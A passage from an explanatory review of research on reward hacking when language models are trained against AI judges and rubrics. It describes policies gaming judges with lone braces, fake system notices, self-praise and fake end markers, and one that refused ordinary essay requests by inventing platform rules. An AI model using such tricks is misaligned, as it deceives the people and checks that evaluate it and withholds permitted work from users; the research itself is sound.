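Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on the pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewards per step for answers that show the pattern at the start of training.

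Suppose a judge accepts a lone brace 90% of the time, but the policy writes one only once in 10,000 answers. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is 0.023 rewards per step. If the policy claims to have checked its answer in 3% of cases, and the judge accepts the claim 30% of the time, the exposure is 2.3 rewards per step. The policy is therefore rewarded for the claim a hundred times as often as for the brace, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept the brace.

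### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues couldn't test this on an ordinary policy because theirs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever wrote non-answers. Even if a judge had accepted every one, a 300-step run would have produced only about eight rewards for them. They therefore taught the policy to write 14 patterns, including the brace and "Thought process:", by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by non-answers.

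Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of these examples. Lyu and colleagues made three starting policies and rotated the percentages among the patterns, so that each pattern had each percentage once. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same throughout, and only the policy's tendency to produce the pattern changed.

They ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, using seven judges and no KL penalty. With four of the judges, they trained all three starting policies on both a hard and an easy set of problems, for 24 runs. With the other three, they used only the hard set, for nine runs. The last three runs were controls with nothing planted. Every ten steps, they tested the policy on a set of test problems. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge was up five percentage points at two checks in a row.

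The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by its frequency in the policy's outputs. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest frequency in two. In five runs it had neither.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would take off, which was after roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. For a pattern with an exposure of 4, that is about 70 steps. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs.

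The false-positive rate alone works better on the broader question of whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 core runs, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate does so 93.7% of the time. A ranking that treats less accurate judges as riskier is right only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

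Lyu and colleagues included the two judges from Huang, Zeng and colleagues in their study. The fine-tuned judge accepted the brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, all three starting policies exploited the fine-tuned judge. Only one exploited the original judge, and it was the only policy with any pattern whose exposure exceeded 1.92. This probably explains the earlier puzzle, although nobody measured how often the 7-billion-parameter policy in that experiment wrote such answers.

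All three runs with planted patterns showed exploitation, and none of the three matching control runs did. In another run without planting, the policy wrote only five non-answers in 76,800 attempts. But 300 steps is too short a run to show that an ordinary policy is safe. The policy of Huang, Zeng and colleagues needed about 450 steps to exploit its judge, and the one that Zhao and colleagues saw collapse into "Thought Process:" also had no planted examples.

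### Predictions made in advance

Ten more runs tested predictions that Lyu and colleagues recorded before training. Four of them repeated earlier runs but added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering a flaw. In two of these four, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited earlier, and the policy exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while those based on the false-positive rate were wrong in all four.

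The other six runs each used two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose pairs whose ranking by exposure differed from their ranking by one of exposure's two factors. The table shows the first of the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
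| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Promise of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Promise of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. In the first two pairs, the judge accepted the losing pattern more often, and in the third, the policy wrote the losing pattern more often. Exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, which was within the range that Lyu and colleagues recorded.

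### Why hard prompts matter

In the 36 runs, the policy exploited patterns only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems in five to seven of eight. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard set but none on the easy set. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems.

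Much of the reason lies in how GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose the judge gives each of eight answers a 1 or a 0 and accepts a share $q$ of them. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each accepted answer an advantage of

$$A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

(The 7 appears because the sample standard deviation divides by one less than the group size.)

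On a hard problem, a lone brace may be the only answer the judge accepts. Then $q$ is 1/8, the brace gets an advantage of about 2.47, and each of the other seven answers gets −0.35. On an easy problem, the judge might accept the brace along with five correct answers, so $q$ is 6/8 and each of the six gets only 0.54. If the judge rejects the brace and accepts six other answers, the brace gets −1.62.

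In the first ten training steps, the judges that policies could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, GRPO gives an accepted non-answer an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one. In GRPO variants that skip the division by the standard deviation, the advantage would still be about twice as large.

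On easy problems, a non-answer can even lose ground on average. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability $f$, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A claim of authority that the judge accepts 61% of the time gets an advantage of about +0.98 when the judge accepts 21% of all answers, but −0.06 when it accepts 64%. This dependence on the overall acceptance rate also explains the one wrong prediction in the masked runs. Exposure favoured a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the notice raised acceptance by only 4 percentage points.

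The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

### How a second exploit replaces the first

Exposure describes the starting policy, which training then changes. As the first exploit fills more of each group, the share of accepted answers rises towards the judge's acceptance rate for that exploit. An exploit that the judge accepts 69% of the time then has no advantage over the other answers in its group, because nearly all of them use the same exploit. A rarer pattern that the judge accepts 86% of the time is still accepted more often than average, so its share grows.

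With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the policy began to exploit the lone brace at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 the second had replaced the first. In all six runs with a later exploit, the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the first. A later exploit can replace the first only if the policy also keeps writing it. In one run, the judge accepted the promise of a proof more often than the claim of authority, but the policy had stopped making the promise, so the claim remained the dominant exploit.

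A pattern with low exposure at the start can still dominate later. In the two-pattern runs, the replacement patterns had exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any pattern that took off in the main runs.

### The same loophole at different times

A training run's settings can also greatly shift the timing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on programming problems, where tests, not a language-model judge, set the reward. The tests had a loophole. In one version, the policy could write its own test function and pass that instead of the real tests. The paper defines onset as the first step at which the policy cheated in at least half of its answers.

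A starting policy that cheated more often did not always reach onset sooner. For the same starting policy, the timing of onset depended on the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. Onset came earlier with more answers per problem, as the $N$ in the exposure formula would suggest. It also came earlier when training began with the easy problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the hard problems are then bunched at the end, where few honest answers compete with the cheats. Their explanation fits the arithmetic above.

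Onset also varied between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others, the error averaged 23.5%. A simulator they fitted to runs of a smaller model had an error of 11.3%. The problem orders they chose with the simulator's help delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

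A lone brace is easy to recognize as a non-answer. Biases towards tone or wording are harder to study, because real judges have several at once and nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with CHERRL, a training environment that adds one known bias to a judge. One judge grades the answer against a rubric, and a second checks whether it has a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

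$$\tilde r=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs.

The first judge is "clean" only in the sense that nobody has added a bonus, so it still has any biases it came with. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

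Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The four biases were towards particular words or phrases, a warm tone, self-praise, and a fixed three-part layout.

To find the onset of hacking in CHERRL, the researchers tracked the average bonus per answer and the share of the highest-scoring answers that showed the feature. They smoothed both over five steps and found the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result as the onset. The lowest threshold for the bonus, 0.08, corresponds to about 16% of answers earning it. The test doesn't require the clean score to fall, so onset marks the spread of a trick, which may come before any harm. Known onsets make CHERRL useful for testing detectors, such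 as an agent that reads training logs.

| Prompts | Bias | Onset (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

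The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before hacking starts. It is the odds that a good answer shows the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. A value of 1 means no association, and 0.53 means the odds were about half as high among good answers.

Within each set of prompts, biases with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain that training for quality also reinforces any feature that good answers happen to share, whereas a feature of poor answers has to spread against that pressure. But each set has only three biases, and both orderings would occur by chance about once in 36 times. The pattern also does not hold when the sets are combined, because the bias with the highest odds ratio had only the third-earliest onset.

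They report that the link also holds with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but their figures don't support this. The check used one bias from each set of prompts, and at both bonus sizes the layout bias had the higher odds ratio but a much later onset. A larger bonus did make hacking start earlier. On HealthBench, onset for the word bias moved from step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 to step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. GRPO doesn't cancel out the size of the bonus because the answers in a group also differ in their clean scores.

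How quickly a trick spread after onset depended on how easily the model could perform it. The HealthBench word bias went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. The layout bias took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the bonus made almost no difference. When a prompt asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66% of the time and the other three features at least 95% of the time.

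No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings: warm tone on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the model rarely wrote blessings in reply to formal instructions, or rigid layouts in reply to medical questions, so it would have needed longer training to learn that these raised its reward.

Models that learned the tricks also scored lower on benchmarks than models trained with the clean reward. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7 and a model trained on VerInstruct with only the clean reward scored 33.3. With the word or layout bias, the score was 27.3, and with self-praise it was 23.7. On HealthBench, training with the clean reward raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Models trained with the word and tone biases missed most of that gain, scoring 44.4 and 43.2, and self-praise lowered the score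 to 36.1.

The result was different on Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge. The model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above the starting model and two points above the cleanly trained one. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that self-praise also raised its score with the Arena-Hard judge.

### Comparing the two accounts

Lyu and colleagues kept the judges unmodified and planted habits in the policy, while CHERRL plants a preference in the judge instead. Both find that answers that trigger a flaw become more common when they score above others in their group. They differ on what else affects when this happens, partly because they study different kinds of flaw.

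A lone brace replaces the answer, so its reward depends only on whether the judge accepts it. A warm closing is added to an answer whose clean score also counts. Suppose answers with the closing have clean scores 0.1 higher than the rest, while answers with self-praise have clean scores 0.2 lower. If the judge adds a bonus of 0.5 for either one, answers with the closing score 0.6 higher than the rest, and answers with self-praise score only 0.3 higher. Unlike exposure, the odds ratio captures this difference.

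The odds ratio does not measure how common a feature is. A closing that appears in 1% of answers can have the same odds ratio as one that appears in 40%, but GRPO has far more chances to reinforce the second. The two settings without hacking suggest that frequency matters. A forecast for biases of tone or style would probably need both measures, but neither study tested the two together.

Both studies used small policies, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and a larger model may find tricks that nobody thought to plant or measure. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were non-answers, and every problem had a whole number as its answer. The runs with two planted patterns are more realistic, since a small amount of cheating can slip into training data, but they cover only two judges. Neither study predicted how an unaltered policy would exploit an unaltered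 judge.

### Errors that spread to new questions

A brace looks the same whatever the question, so each time the judge accepts one, it reinforces the same habit. Many of the judge's other errors apply only to one answer to one question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared the two kinds of error in 814 runs that taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judge classed each response as correct, wrong or an admission of ignorance, which earned 1, 0 or 0.5 respectively.

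When a judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the policy mostly learned to give that answer only to that question. On training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from the policies they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Policies did apply a preference about the form of answers more widely. In all eight runs in which the grader rewarded long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions.

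When a judge is wrong about a whole kind of question, its errors also spread to questions of that kind that were not in training. This includes wrong rejections, which exposure misses because it counts only false positives. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training data about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, none of which had appeared in the training data.

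To check that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance changed all 12 by hand and left the other verdicts on the 750 training questions unchanged. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, the policy refused 5% of questions when the grader accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected them. The policy trained by the strict judge could still name the capitals, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused.

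## Do detailed rubrics or stronger judges prevent it?

A developer can write a detailed rubric, which leaves the judge less to decide, or use a stronger judge, which makes fewer mistakes. Both reduce reward hacking, but neither stopped it in experiments from 2025 and 2026. Some policies learned a trick that fooled strong judges but would fool few users.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Here is a fuller version of the tenant's rubric, with a penalty for false statements.

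| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that the landlord has 30 days to return the deposit | 4 |
| Advises sending a written demand and keeping a copy | 3 |
| Mentions small-claims court | 3 |
| Makes a false statement about the law | −2 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that allows for such negative weights:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

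where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. An answer earns the weight of every good feature it has and every bad feature it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose one reply gives the deadline and the advice about the demand, leaves out the court and says nothing false. It earns (4 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.75. Another reply covers all three points but invents a fine that the landlord must pay. It earns 10/12, or 0.83. Training would favour the second reply, even though the judge marked every criterion correctly.

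Real rubrics are much longer. Those in the medical part of RubricHub, a public collection, have about 30 criteria on average, according to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper includes one for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its 16 criteria reward a brief, direct answer, but also a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". The policy never sees the rubric, so it can only learn what such rubrics tend to reward.

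### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics from RubricHub to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each subject they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

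On answers from the untrained policy, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors favoured the policy.

To follow hacking as it developed, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers every 25 steps with its answers 25 steps earlier. They looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge had not marked as met at the earlier check but did now. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

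$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

The rate is the share of points newly credited by the training judge that the whole panel rejects. Suppose the training judge newly credits criteria worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the whole panel rejects the ones worth 3 and 2. The rate is then 5/10, or 50%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate rose similarly to that of the 7-billion-parameter policy.

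The rate measures only new credits, so it can rise even if the policy finds no new ways to earn mistaken ones. This happens when real improvement slows and mistaken credits become a larger share of the new credits. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy before the decline began.

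Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The original model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score rose to 0.293 at step 200, but by step 450 the policy had lost about a fifth of that gain (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%). With the strong judge, the score rose to 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all these judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, gpt-oss-120b scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Since gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credits it gave in training that the panel rejected may have been correct. The two training judges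 were only four to six points apart, but by the end of training the exploitation rate was roughly three times as high with GPT-4o-mini.

### How judges give too much credit

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each one, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The tenant's rubric can illustrate them:

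- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). The rubric asks for a written demand and for keeping a copy. The reply mentions only the demand, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
- Credit for something the answer only implies (34.6%). The reply says that the landlord has missed the legal deadline, and the judge fills in the 30 days that the reply never states.
- Loose matching (29.4%). The reply says that tenants must give 30 days' notice before they move out, and the judge accepts this as the deadline for the deposit.

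The grading prompt told the judges to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it, apart from lists of examples. This evidently did not prevent the errors. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Splitting "a written demand and a copy" into two criteria should prevent some errors of the first kind, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

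### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

The invented fine in the tenant example earned a high reward without any mistake by the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of the same problem in the medical policy they trained with the strong judge. The panel compared the policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

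The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The reason may be that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false medical claim. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should contain.

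During training, the share of "containing" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoiding" criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. These are only correlations, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a policy with differently weighted rubrics to test the cause.

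The prompt for the comparison without a rubric also instructed the panel to penalize padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of the preference for the original model may come from that prompt, and no human readers compared the answers. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid, which may have helped, but the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the questions also differ.

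### Changing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding part of the rubric. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models on separate benchmark questions. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so using it for every training answer would have been expensive.

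Without any remedy, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising and reached 72%.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and always keeps at least three criteria. The reward becomes

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,s_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

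where $s_k$ is the judge's mark, and $m_k$ is 1 for the criteria that remain and 0 for the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same shortened rubric, because otherwise an answer could win just by drawing easier criteria. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. Both lead by 4 points under the full rubric. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than a broad improvement. The trick still raises the reward on average, so dropout may slow its spread but doesn't remove the incentive. Yang and colleagues present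 this argument as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The table shows the reference scores of the 8-billion-parameter models. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

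Dropout hardly changed the peak but made the later decline smaller. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have produced a policy that scored about ten points higher than the late average with dropout, but finding that peak requires a reference judge. When dropout removed about 60% of the criteria, though, the late medical score was half a point lower than without dropout.

The science policies trained without dropout ended up writing mostly headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer ran to the length limit. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini marked 88% to 90% of criteria as met both with and without dropout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 53.4% of the criteria for the policy with 50% dropout and 46.0% for the policy without it. The largest gain was on criteria that required a comparison, where the share accepted rose from 41.9% to 55.9%.

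Nearly all these results come from single runs, and scores can vary substantially by chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout, and the late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The two dropout runs differed by as much as the largest gain from dropout in medicine. The science results are more convincing because all six dropout runs, across three model sizes, scored higher than the matching run without dropout.

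Dropout also works less well when criteria in a rubric overlap. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow has several criteria about the ages at which it is most common. If two criteria cover the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, both are absent at only one step in four. Yang and colleagues therefore tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole.

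Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject. The largest difference, again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, comes from the later of two runs with each method. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

### Telling excellent answers from very good ones

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) improve the rubric before training starts. Like Khalaf and colleagues, they argue that a judge's errors matter most among the answers it scores highest.

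Suppose the quality of a policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer uses best-of-nine sampling. A perfect judge picks answers with an average quality of 0.90. A judge that ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order does practically as well, because the best of nine almost never comes from that half. If the judge instead reverses the order of the better half, the average falls to 0.60.

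Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the judge's scores are also spread evenly, the average quality of the optimized policy is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answer at position $u$ in the judge's ranking. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further, and the exponential then puts almost all the weight on the top of the ranking.

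Very good answers often tie on a rubric because they meet the same criteria. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues build the rubric in stages:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric for the prompt.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score a pool of answers from strong models.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or sharpens criteria that tell them apart.
4. The judge scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats.

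In one medical example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied at first. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer had done so.

They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. For evaluation, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base. In medicine, a policy trained on the first rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons and scored 0.300 on HealthBench. Training on rubrics refined with four pairs of strong, varied answers raised these figures to 34.4% and 0.351. Refining with one pair of answers from a weaker model hardly changed the win rate and lowered the HealthBench score slightly, to 0.291. In finance, the four-pair refinement raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%.

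In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer but eventually declined too.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that differences between the writer's and the judge's preferences would not confound the comparison. The win rates therefore show how well a policy learned to produce responses that GPT-4.1 would pick, so the HealthBench gain is better evidence of real improvement.

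Even the refined rubrics were poor at telling strong answers apart. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, counting ties as failures. In the medical rubrics, 16.7% of the refinements required an explicit statement, while only 6.6% added a penalty or prohibition. This kind of refinement probably leaves most of the weight on things an answer should include, the same imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in RubricHub.

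Another limitation is that the answers came from strong models that had not been trained against the rubric. A criterion that separates two honest, well-informed answers may fail to penalize an answer that merely claims to meet the rubric.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can also become stronger by writing out its reasoning before it gives a score. Such judges usually do better on fixed tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether they are also safer to train against. Their design follows the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, with gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge:

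1. gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written, a step called distillation. They then trained with GRPO, where a predicted score $\hat s$ earned $1-(\hat s-s)^2/81$ if the reference score was $s$.
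3. The judges trained policies built from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, again with GRPO.
4. gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their reference scores fell. Larger judges generally let reference scores peak higher and fall later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. Neither did KL penalties of four different strengths. Liu and colleagues also gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b, and the policies still hacked it.

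Training against the distilled reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters produced useless answers, though the scores alone would have suggested success. The reference score rose along with the training judge's score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge learned to refuse requests. When a prompt asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy wrote that the platform's rules did not allow it to write text. It added a fake end-of-answer marker, then praised the refusal as if it were a separate assessor. It also made up a rule that banned exactly this kind of essay. gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule in its reasoning, concluded that the refusal was correct, and gave the answer 9 out of 9.

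Liu and colleagues read 100 of the policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout. The judge's prompt already warned against answers crafted to get a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt to target this strategy specifically, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on version 2.0 of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The refusing policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored much lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39.1%.

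Another Llama policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. This policy used a different tactic, adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the other answer might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked down the other answer. The policy also used fake end markers and repeatedly praised its own work.

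All these scores include Arena-Hard's correction for style, which did not stop the tactics. Policies built from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the starting model matters too. Training against a reasoning judge also took a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours.

### Why distillation mattered

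To find out what made the reasoning judges different, Liu and colleagues trained some of them with GRPO alone, without distillation. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, and how the reference scores of the policies trained with that judge changed.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
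| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Very high |

Agreement did not predict the outcome. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet their policies had very different reference scores. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but was among those that led to hacking.

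Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reasoning of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, to train policies that the reference judge rates highly. But the way the policies earned those ratings suggests a less flattering explanation. A small judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also learn to overrate official-sounding refusals, so a policy that exploits this weakness in the small judge gets high scores from gpt-oss-120b too. Judges trained without distillation probably had different weaknesses, and exploiting those did not work on gpt-oss-120b.

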